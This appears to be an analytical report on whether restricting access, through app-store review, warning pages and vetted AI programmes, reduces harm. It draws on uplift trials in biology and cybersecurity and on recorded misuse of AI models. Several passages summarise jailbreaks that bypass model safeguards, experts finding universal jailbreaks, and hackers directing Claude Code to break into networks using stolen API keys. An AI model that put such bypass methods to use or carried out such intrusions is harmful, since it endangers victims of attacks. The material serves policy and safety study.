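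Stricter review would reach only part of the problem. Nudify websites receive over 40 million visitors a month, according to a report that Mai and colleagues cite. In a George Mason University survey of 557 American teenagers, more than half said they had used a nudify tool to make at least one image of themselves or someone else, and more than a third said they had been victims. The lead researcher says in Claims Journal's *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says* (2026) that many already knew how to reach such tools through websites or messaging apps. In the formula for net reduction, the share of this abuse that runs through app stores (*c*) is therefore well below 1, and the share of people who would go elsewhere if the stores stopped them (*d*) could be high.

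## Experiments on warnings, friction and AI assistance

A gate prevents harm only if it stops people who would otherwise have continued, and only if the capability it withholds would have helped them. Experiments can test these conditions separately, which figures from app stores and police forces rarely allow. In two randomised trials, warning pages cut the number of people trying to enter an illicit-looking website by roughly a third. Results on AI assistance vary much more. In a 2025 trial, novices with leading AI models were no more likely to complete a core set of laboratory tasks than those without them, but in another study, novices with such models scored over three times as high on biology questions as those without. In cybersecurity, an AI agent in 2026 took under an hour to complete challenges that almost nobody had completed with 2025 chatbots.

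### Warnings that protect the user

Browsers warn people before opening a page that may contain malware, imitate a bank or have a faulty encrypted connection. *Alice in Warningland*, a 2013 field study by Akhawe and Felt, examined responses to over 25 million of these warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's encryption warnings.

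Without a warning, the page would have opened, so these figures are a fairly direct measure of how many visits the warnings stopped. They are a less direct measure of harm, because some of the pages were probably safe, especially those with encryption faults, which often result from a website owner's carelessness.

The design of a warning can matter as much as its subject. Chrome users continued past 70% of encryption warnings, about twice the rate for Firefox users. Google later redesigned Chrome's warning to steer people visually towards the safe choice while still letting anyone continue, and the share who turned back rose from 37% to 62%.

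People who see these warnings, like most phone owners, usually want the protection. The 24-hour wait for unregistered Android apps also protects the user and is a much bigger obstacle, though a scammer may be urging the user to wait until it ends.

### Warnings that deter an offender

*Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a warning would stop people looking for illicit material. The researchers ran a fitness website aimed at young Australian men, with adverts for a fake site that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. The 528 people who clicked did not know they were in an experiment. Some went straight to the fake site's entrance page. Others first saw a warning that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime, either as text or with a short animation of a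 man being arrested.

| Group | People | Reached the entrance page | Tried to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 102 | 96 (94%) | 61 (60%) |
| Text warning | 177 | 98 (55%) | 76 (43%) |
| Text and animation | 249 | 117 (47%) | 94 (38%) |

The text warning reduced attempts to enter by 28%, and the animated one by 37%. Compared with no warning, the odds of giving up were 2.0 times as high with the text warning (95% confidence interval 1.2–3.2) and 2.5 times as high with the animated one (1.5–3.9). These effects are unlikely to be due to chance, though the difference between the two warnings could easily be.

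After the text warning, 57% of people gave up, but 40% gave up without any warning. An operator without a control group would therefore have overestimated the warning's effect. Counts of people who abandon a request after an AI model refuses it also include some who would have given up anyway.

The people who continued past a warning were also more determined as a group. Among people who reached the entrance page, 64% of those who had seen no warning tried to enter, compared with 78–80% of those who had clicked past one. A second warning would probably have stopped a smaller share of people than the first.

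An earlier trial by much the same team used the same fitness website to advertise "barely legal" pornography, a legal stand-in for child abuse material. Of the 100 people who saw no warning, 73% tried to enter, compared with 48% of the 99 who read that viewing the material might be illegal and lead to arrest. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that reviews crime-prevention programmes, rates such warnings "Effective" based on the two trials.

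That rating may be too high. Most participants had come across an advert on a fitness website, so they were probably less committed than people who search for abuse material. The researchers also couldn't see whether those who gave up went to another site. In the formula for net reduction, the trials suggest that a warning alone might give a *b* of about a third among casual users, but they don't estimate *d*.

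Newer studies observe people who were actively searching. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (2026) uses Google's logs and helpline traffic from several countries. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (2026) reports that after Google changed the format and wording of its warning, people triggered it again less often within the same search session. The comparison was not randomised, and Google's logs would not distinguish someone who stopped searching from someone who moved to another search engine.

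Ahmia, a search engine for the dark web, blocks searches for abuse material and shows a warning with a link to anonymous help. Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026) reports that Ahmia blocked more than 3 million searches in 140 days and that 12% of the warnings led to a click for help. Click rates rose from about 9% to about 16% after the organisation redesigned and rotated the messages. These clicks are a hopeful sign, but they don't show that people stopped searching.

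Deterrent warnings seem weaker than protective ones, though the evidence is mixed. In the image-sharing trial, 45–53% of people turned back at the warning, compared with 75–90% at the browsers' malware and phishing warnings. But only 30% turned back at Chrome's original encryption warning, which was also meant to protect users.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Stopping someone from using an AI model matters more if the model would have helped them. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the evaluation group METR (2026). It was unclear whether a novice could use such answers to do the laboratory work.

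Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked without instruction in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much they helped without that part of gated access.

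The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together they modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main test was whether participants completed the three middle tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

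This is weak evidence that AI made no difference. The interval ranges from a three-quarters reduction in success to a 2.6-fold increase. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but there were so few successes that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other results suggest modest help. In the AI group, 68.8% completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner, and a larger share of the AI group completed each of 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across four tasks. When Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

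The models were least useful where participants needed precise technical answers. They often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the DNA assembly task, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show how to carry out the physical steps. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

Participants used models that are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate and mention newer biology tools that make fewer errors in sequence analysis. Repeating the experiment with current models could produce a very different result.

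### Larger effects on written tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect when novices worked only at a computer. The 57 participants answered difficult questions or completed coding tasks from eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it. The odds of a correct response were 4.16 times as high with AI (95% confidence interval 2.63–6.87). The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but accuracy itself was about 3.4 times as high.

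The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. On most sets, the best model working alone did better than the novices with AI, so the novices were not getting as much help from the models as they could have.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly found that non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology experiment as people using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8–7.9). The institute, a government body, also reports that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This seems to conflict with Hong and colleagues' findings, but the institute gives no success rate for a comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much of that success was due to AI.

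The gap between the trials is more likely due to the type of task than to better models, because Zhang and colleagues' participants mostly used models from the same period as those in the laboratory trial. Someone answering a written question can submit what the model wrote, and many participants seem to have done so. Growing cells takes practice and judgement as well as correct instructions.

The measured benefit of AI also depends on what information the comparison group has. In one virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave all participants the key scientific paper, and the advantage of AI disappeared. People without AI scored 58%, and people with it scored 53%. This result is only suggestive, because a missing section of the instructions and some model refusals also affected the task, but it matches the prediction of the marginal-risk framework.

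In a third type of study, experts grade attack plans that nobody carries out. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, recruited 527 non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. Some had an unreleased AI model and others had only a search engine, and the graders did not know who had which. An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least 10% of the grading scale, both when people wrote a plan with AI and when they used AI to revise an earlier one.

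Only the radiological plans met this standard. The biological plans showed no material uplift. Graders rated 19% of the AI-assisted ones as expert level or better, which would have looked alarming without a comparison group.

Because the study required improvement in both new and revised plans, it could miss a real effect that appeared in only one of them. It could also overstate AI's effect on revised plans, because nobody revised a plan without AI and some of the improvement could have come from a second day of work. Most of the researchers worked for Amazon, which was testing its own model. They report that the company added safeguards before release and that the model then fell below the threshold in every domain.

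### How quickly the cybersecurity results changed

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND had 157 people attempt simulated cyberattacks and gave half of them access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The trial had three attack chains, each a series of steps that ended with a successful attack.

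In most comparisons, AI made no statistically clear difference to whether people completed a whole chain. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical experience. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which suggests that AI helped them get started and perhaps kept them motivated.

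A few months later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models run programs and carry out long tasks. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, they report that Claude Code, using models available to the public in April 2026, solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

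The models had improved, but their role had also changed. In the first study, a person asked a chatbot for advice and had to carry it out, while in the second the AI did the work, so the user's lack of skill hardly mattered. Laboratory biology still requires a person to do the physical work, which may be why results there have changed less, although nobody can be sure without a newer trial.

The second study had no human participants, so it did not measure whether real novices would install the tool and use it successfully. The target systems were also undefended. Sperisen and colleagues point out that real defenders might notice an attack and could use AI themselves.

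### How much safeguards got in the way

Refusals are the AI equivalent of a warning page, and some of these trials recorded how people dealt with them. In Aguirre and colleagues' trial, half of the AI users had at least one request refused, and 40% of those users needed three or more follow-up attempts. Refusals slowed people down, but the trial did not compare models with and without safeguards, so it can't show how many attacks the refusals prevented.

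Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly reduce misuse. This conclusion goes further than their evidence because participants were answering test questions, many of which may not have warranted a refusal. Participants who were never refused would have had no difficulty to report.

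Expert tests show that the effort needed to bypass AI safeguards varies widely. The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak, a method that bypasses safeguards for many harmful requests, in every system it has tested. Its experts took 10 minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model and over seven hours in another released six months later. The first attack used a publicly known weakness, while the second required a new method, which a novice would probably take far longer to develop. If people respond to effort as they did in the warning trials, the second model's safeguards would stop many more casual users than the first model's, even though experts could break both.

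### How uplift limits what a gate can prevent

Uplift trials can help estimate the minimum value of *q* in the formula for net reduction, which depends on what people could do without AI. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 people who attempt something harmful would succeed with ordinary tools, and 14 would succeed with a model. Blocking all 1,000 from every such model would prevent four of the 14 successes, or 29%. In general, if AI multiplies the success rate by *u*, the largest possible reduction is 1 − 1/*u*, and the minimum value of *q* is 1/*u*.

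| Result | Success with AI relative to without (*u*) | Most a perfect gate could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, core laboratory tasks | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | Nothing (0–62%) |
| Hong and colleagues, typical laboratory task | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) | 30% (0–62%) |
| Zhang and colleagues, biology problems | About 3.4 | About 71% |

These limits assume that the same number of people would try with or without AI. If access to a model also leads more people to try, as the early gains in the cybersecurity trial suggest it might, a gate could prevent more.

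Success at one task is also several steps away from harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Removing that uplift could reduce success at the laboratory work by at most 80%, but removing all of the increase in outbreak likelihood would cut that likelihood only by half. The smaller effect on outbreaks makes sense if an attack has other difficult stages, or if some outbreaks would come from accidents in which AI played no part.

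In the simulated cyberattacks, almost no novices completed the harder attack chains without AI, while the AI agent always did. Restricting access to AI could therefore prevent up to nearly 100% of novices' successful attacks on those chains. But the agent ran on models that anyone with an account could use, so restricting Claude Mythos to vetted users can't prevent attacks that those models already make possible.

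## Recorded misuse of AI models behind accounts and vetting

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that hackers used the company's ordinary models to steal data from companies and governments between December 2025 and August 2026. The company found no hacking on Claude Mythos, which it reserved for vetted users, or on Claude Fable, the public version with dangerous cyber functions blocked. This result is consistent with these restrictions working, but it would not be surprising even if they did little, because few people could use Mythos and Fable was available for only about a quarter of the period.

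### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI tried a milder restriction in 2019 by releasing its text generator GPT-2 in stages. After releasing the second-largest version in August, it planned to publish the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or malicious use gave it a reason not to.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had not found anyone doing it. Misuse was at least possible, because OpenAI's research partners had trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

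Staging probably contributed little to this record. Anyone could download each version once it was out, so the restriction only delayed access, and OpenAI had no logs of what people did with their copies. The company acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. It also expected misuse to become more likely as text generators became more reliable, so criminals may have found GPT-2 too unreliable to be useful.

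The last delay also kept very little from the public. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the version already public.

### How the 2026 programmes chose their users

Anthropic chose the first users of Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which began in April. The company invited organisations that build or maintain critical software, including Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. They could use the model to look for flaws in their systems and test their defences with simulated attacks.

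In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in sectors such as power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet security requirements before getting access, and a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had also received access.

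OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February. Individuals could join by submitting a photo of a government-issued ID, which the company Persona processed (Willison, 2026). In April, OpenAI announced it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

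The same month, OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse fewer security requests, to a limited group who had gone through further vetting. It warned that customers who wanted OpenAI to keep no record of their use might face limits, especially if they reached the model through another company's platform, where OpenAI might know less about who they were and what they were doing.

By May, OpenAI had three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a software flaw that was already public. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a program that exploited the flaw. For a verified user, GPT-5.5 wrote the program but would not run it against a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered only to defenders of critical infrastructure, wrote the program and ran it against a live server. OpenAI used stronger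 verification and monitoring for misuse with this model.

OpenAI did not expect GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, because it had mainly trained the model to refuse less. As with Mythos and Fable, vetting therefore restricts access to a capability only as long as the public version's safeguards hold. Someone who finds a broad jailbreak for the public version can get much of what vetted users have.

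### When the US government decided who had access

The worry about jailbreaks led to the year's strictest restriction on model access. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to some Glasswing partners on 9 June. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using either model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone.

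The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and used it to find several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was too minor to justify withdrawing the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company later tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

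Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But if it is right, *q* in the formula for net reduction was close to 1 for this capability, so withdrawing Fable could have prevented almost no harm from it.

On 26 June, the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", according to a letter described by Fortune (2026). The government lifted the remaining controls four days later (see also Sobhan, 2026). By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also wrongly flagged more requests from people writing and debugging code.

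The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went to about 20 partners on 26 June, and that the government had approved each one. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) uses milder wording, describing a preview for partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Classifiers could pause an answer while a larger model reviewed the conversation, and flagged activity could lead to a review of the whole account. OpenAI objected to making government-approved lists the norm. It began releasing Sol to the public on 9 July, after the administration approved, according to Quartz (2026).

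These restrictions could have produced useful evidence about gates, since both had exact start and end dates. Anthropic could have compared misuse of its older models before, during and after the shutdown to see whether hackers moved to them, but its account of the episode contains no such figures. The comparison might not have revealed much, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and few hackers would have had time to start relying on it.

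### Access at the end of 2026

Both companies have since widened access. In August, Anthropic put Mythos 5 inside a product that scans a customer's code and lists flaws with suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, because customers cannot steer the model towards writing an attack. The protection depends partly on customers scanning only code they own, since a list of flaws in someone else's software would help an attacker.

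In October, Anthropic reorganised its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations that test systems by attacking them with permission | Organisations that do such tests on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Main checks | Identity and a description of the work | Also evidence of professional testing, such as certifications or past reports | Also an in-depth review with the US government |
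| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

The Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access. All three tiers include Claude Mythos 5.2, the version released in November, so its vetted users have passed very different checks. Anthropic describes the model as available to vetted organisations, but the programme's rules also allow individuals, such as independent researchers and bug bounty hunters. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

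Some requests remain off limits in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic normally keeps records of what members do, but organisations with an existing exemption can use the programme internally without any data retention, so some trusted users are among the hardest to monitor.

People can use Claude Fable 5.2 without vetting. OpenAI also still appears to have a separate model for security work, since Anthropic's published comparison for Mythos 5.2 includes one called GPT-6 Cyber.

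### What hackers did with ordinary access

The best-documented misuse involves models open to anyone with an account. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the total number of such bans was higher.

Most of these people were preparing attacks. Two-thirds (560) used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. The share that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They think hackers were getting more help from AI, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught, so it doesn't measure how common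 such misuse was among all users.

The most dangerous case was a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The attackers connected Claude Code to standard hacking tools and gave it general directions. Claude Code searched for weak points, broke in through a flaw in a public web server, collected passwords and keys, and used them to get further into the victim's systems. A person directed the final download of the stolen data. The campaign compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

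Guru and colleagues gave this group the maximum risk score of 100, although it used only 30 of the hacking techniques they tracked, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users each used. The group stood out because Claude carried out most of the attack instead of giving advice. A monitoring system that looked only for unusual techniques could easily have underestimated the group.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes later cases, which the company chose because they were notable or new.

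| Offender | How far they got |
|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state spies | Targeted more than 20 organisations and took email from at least eight |
| Extortionists linked to the ShinyHunters group | Took over a terabyte of data from one technology company and got into airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two university students | Targeted about 50 organisations, stole student data and found unknown flaws in a major security product |
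| Lone French-speaking activist | Took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions |
| Russian-speaking criminals who wanted an unreleased Claude model | Stole one AI company's keys and attacked about 30 others, but never reached the model |

Anthropic stopped each of these operations on its service and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where it thought appropriate. In most cases, the offenders had already done serious damage.

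### Whether monitoring caught them or open access let them in

Anthropic identified and banned even suspected state spies, who are presumably good at hiding. It also used what it learned to improve its classifiers. If these users had run a downloaded model on their own machines, nobody would have been able to notice.

But a ban can prevent only later attacks. Suppose a hacker would have robbed ten companies in a year and the developer bans them after the third. The ban prevents at most seven of the ten thefts, even though the developer can report a 100% success rate at catching this hacker. If the hacker carries on with another model, the ban prevents fewer.

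AI has also left providers less time to ban an account before the harm is done. One of the extortionists' breaches took hours from first access to bulk data theft. In another, they went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A team that investigates accounts over days or weeks cannot prevent such a theft, although it may prevent the next one. Classifiers that check requests as they arrive have a better chance, but these hackers evidently got many requests past the safeguards on the ordinary models.

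General access let these people use the models, but it isn't clear that vetting would have stopped all of them. The French-speaking activist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the secret codes that let a customer's software use a model. The extortionists used another stolen key for about three weeks. In both cases, the activity appeared to come from a legitimate customer, so an identity check on the account's owner would have found nothing wrong.

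The security rules in the Cyber Verification Program may therefore matter as much as the identity checks. Defense Access requires members to replace API keys at least every seven days and will stop accepting them on 15 December. The higher tiers already require members to disable API keys. A seven-day limit would have shortened both of the campaigns above, unless the hackers could also steal the replacement keys. Some criminals steal new logins by leaving software on a victim's device that sends them each one.

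Some hackers also have real professional credentials. One of the Chinese students had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive security job at another. One of the extortionists claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to companies they had broken into and extorted. Defense Access is meant partly for people who do such work. Vetting would probably deter many casual offenders, but this record gives reason to doubt that it would exclude the skilled ones who do the most harm.

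### Why a clean record for vetted models is weak evidence

Anthropic's report covers 274 days. Fable was available for about 65 of them, because it came out in June and then went offline for nearly three weeks. Mythos Preview was available from April, but only to selected organisations.

We can learn little from finding no hackers in such a small group. Suppose an ordinary AI service has 100 million users and its investigators find 50 serious hackers in nine months, or one for every 2 million users. Suppose also that a vetted programme has 20,000 users. If its users were just as likely to be hackers, investigators would expect to find 0.01 hackers in the same period. Even if its users were 100 times as likely, there would still be a 37% chance of finding none.

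To compare vetted and open access properly, a developer would need to publish four figures for each:

- the number of users
- the number of harmful attempts
- the share of those attempts that it detected
- the harm that resulted.

The statement that investigators found no hacking on Mythos or Fable includes none of these. The first is the easiest to publish, and on its own would be enough to show whether a record of no cases means anything.

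Having outside experts review a random sample of sessions from professional testers and ordinary users would be a better way to compare misuse than counting automated alerts. Testers write exploits for a living, so their accounts may trigger far more alerts even if every tester is honest. The developer could also hire people to apply under false identities and count how many it admitted, which would directly measure part of the leakage. It would need to count misuse by outsiders too, since at least one group got into Mythos without permission.

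Fable's record may become better evidence because the model is open to the public. If a year passes with many millions of users and no recorded misuse, Fable's classifiers are probably preventing a lot of hacking. But under the system Anthropic introduced in July, requests that Fable's safeguards blocked went to an older model, Opus 4.8, so some hackers who started with Fable could appear in the records as users of Opus.

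### Flaws found and repaired

More information is available about what defenders achieved. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

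Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan over 1,000 open-source projects for flaws, and the model rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical. Security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 of these. They judged 91% to be real flaws, but only 62% to be as serious as the model had estimated.

Repairs were much slower, even for serious flaws. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 of these to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%). In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier found the low number of patches suspicious and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic gave a reasonable but partial explanation that many reports were recent, some maintainers may have fixed flaws without announcing it, and others were so overloaded that they asked the company to slow down.

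Publicly available models have also helped fix many flaws. In its first three weeks, Anthropic's Claude Security tool helped business customers patch over 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could use. By April, OpenAI's Codex Security had contributed to fixes for more than 3,000 serious flaws. Anthropic says its business customers patched flaws faster than open-source projects largely because they were fixing their own code, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers. For many flaws, the obstacle was therefore a shortage of people to fix them, which access to a better model would not have solved.

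Firefox is the most convincing example of defenders using the head start that restricting Mythos gave them. The tenfold increase suggests that an older model would have missed many of these flaws, although Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

This head start was short. In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. By 26 June, less than three months after Glasswing began, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits. Sol could not produce a complete working attack on Firefox or Chromium by itself, and it had safeguards, so attackers did not gain everything Glasswing's partners had. But maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos had found, and those with a long queue of reports could easily have needed more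 time than the head start gave them.

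## How harmful use moves to other channels

Researchers saw only about 1 in 80 of the unwanted apps that disappeared from Google Play in 2019 turn up in another Android store. When the model-sharing site Civitai banned AI models of real people in 2025, users saved more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to another site. An app that moves to a smaller store usually loses most of its audience, while a copied AI model works as well as the original. Displacement can therefore undo more of a gate's effect for AI models than for apps, unless the models people can still get are noticeably worse.

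### Unwanted apps that changed stores

Shen, Vervier and Stringhini (2022), in *A Large-scale Temporal Measurement of Android Malicious Apps*, used records from 11.7 million customers of NortonLifeLock between January 2019 and February 2020. Like Kotzias and colleagues, they counted a file as unwanted if at least four antivirus programs flagged it. They could identify the store or other installer that supplied the unwanted apps on 2.46 million of the phones.

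The average unwanted app lasted 78 days on Google Play and about 30 days in the stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi and Oppo. The researchers calculated this from phone data by counting the days between the first and last recorded install of each file. This underestimates how long apps lasted in every store, because a file can stay available after its last recorded install. The underestimate is probably smallest for Google Play, since a store with more customers produces more installs to record, so part of the gap between Google and the others may not be real.

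Phone owners were also slow to remove unwanted apps, keeping them for about three weeks after a security app had detected them. Android doesn't let ordinary security apps delete other apps on their own.

Shen and colleagues recorded 886 moves from Google Play to another store, equal to 1.2% of the about 74,000 unwanted files that disappeared from Google Play during the study. Across all the stores they followed, 3,533 apps moved.

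The 1.2% is probably much too low as an estimate of *d*, the share of people stopped by a gate who go elsewhere. The researchers counted a move only if the identical file appeared in a second store after its last appearance in the first. A developer who alters an app slightly before submitting it elsewhere creates a new file, and one who switches to websites or chat messages doesn't show up in any store. Newer versions in the same store had probably replaced some of the 74,000 files. The method can also overcount moves, because an app may have been in both stores all along, with its installs recorded at different times.

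The study is more useful for estimating *q*, the harm people do elsewhere relative to the harm they would otherwise have done, because it shows how apps fared after they moved.

| Store the apps moved to | Average days there, all unwanted apps | Average days there, apps that moved in | Phones reached in the previous store | Phones reached in the new store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 78 | 58 | 964 | 3,003 |
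| Huawei | 30 | 64 | 1,039 | 1,543 |
| Bazaar | 66 | 64 | 121 | 284 |
| Samsung | 53 | 24 | 1,599 | 394 |
| Xiaomi | 30 | 10 | 4,065 | 471 |
| Oppo | 28 | 10 | 3,364 | 296 |

Apps that moved to the Samsung, Xiaomi or Oppo stores reached 1,161 phones there, compared with 9,028 in the stores they had left. That suggests a *q* of about 0.13 for these apps, although it compares their reach with what it was before they moved instead of what it would have been if they had stayed. The apps that moved also disappeared sooner than other unwanted apps in the same stores. Shen and colleagues think this is partly because the other stores already had a signature to look for once the first store had detected an app.

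Huawei's store seems to have used such signatures less, since apps that moved there lasted twice as long as the store's average. Apps that moved to Google Play tripled their reach. One repackaged app infected three phones through Oppo's store and two through Vivo's, then 215 through Google Play. Stricter review in a small store could therefore increase harm if it pushed developers to try a larger store and that store accepted their apps.

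Some apps also survived removal because backups carried them to new phones. Samsung's phone-transfer tool copied about 14,000 unwanted apps to more than 35,000 new phones, where they stayed for 93 days on average. Other developers kept their apps in the store but changed them. On Google Play, 1,349 apps switched from one family of unwanted software to another between versions and lasted 250 days on average. A few may only have changed their advertising supplier, since antivirus programs flag some advertising code as unwanted.

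### Language models without safeguards

Someone who wants an ungated language model only has to find a copy, which is easier than finding new customers, as an app developer must after changing stores. The most likely place to look is Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 language models there that lacked effective safeguards.

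Hugging Face hosted over 700,000 language models in 2024, far too many to test one by one. The researchers gathered 17,104, mostly by searching for 15 terms such as "uncensored" and "NSFW". They labelled some of these from their descriptions, then trained a classifier to judge whether the rest lacked safeguards, based on their descriptions and the models and data used to make them. To check the results, they put harmful questions to 84 of the models judged to lack safeguards. Those models answered 69% of the questions, while a comparison group of 22 models with safeguards answered 23%.

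Two-thirds of the models in the sample lacked safeguards because the researchers had searched for such models. The 11,598 models are less than 2% of everything on Hugging Face. The true number is probably higher, since the search would miss models whose descriptions don't mention the subject. But the models are less varied than the count suggests, because 8,647 of them were versions of others, compressed so that people can run them on cheaper computers.

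The models averaged about 15,500 downloads each, or roughly 180 million in total. Ten models accounted for nearly half of these downloads. The most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had almost 20 million. It is a general-purpose model that its maker released without moderation so that others could build on it. Most of those who downloaded it were probably students, researchers and companies with no harmful purpose.

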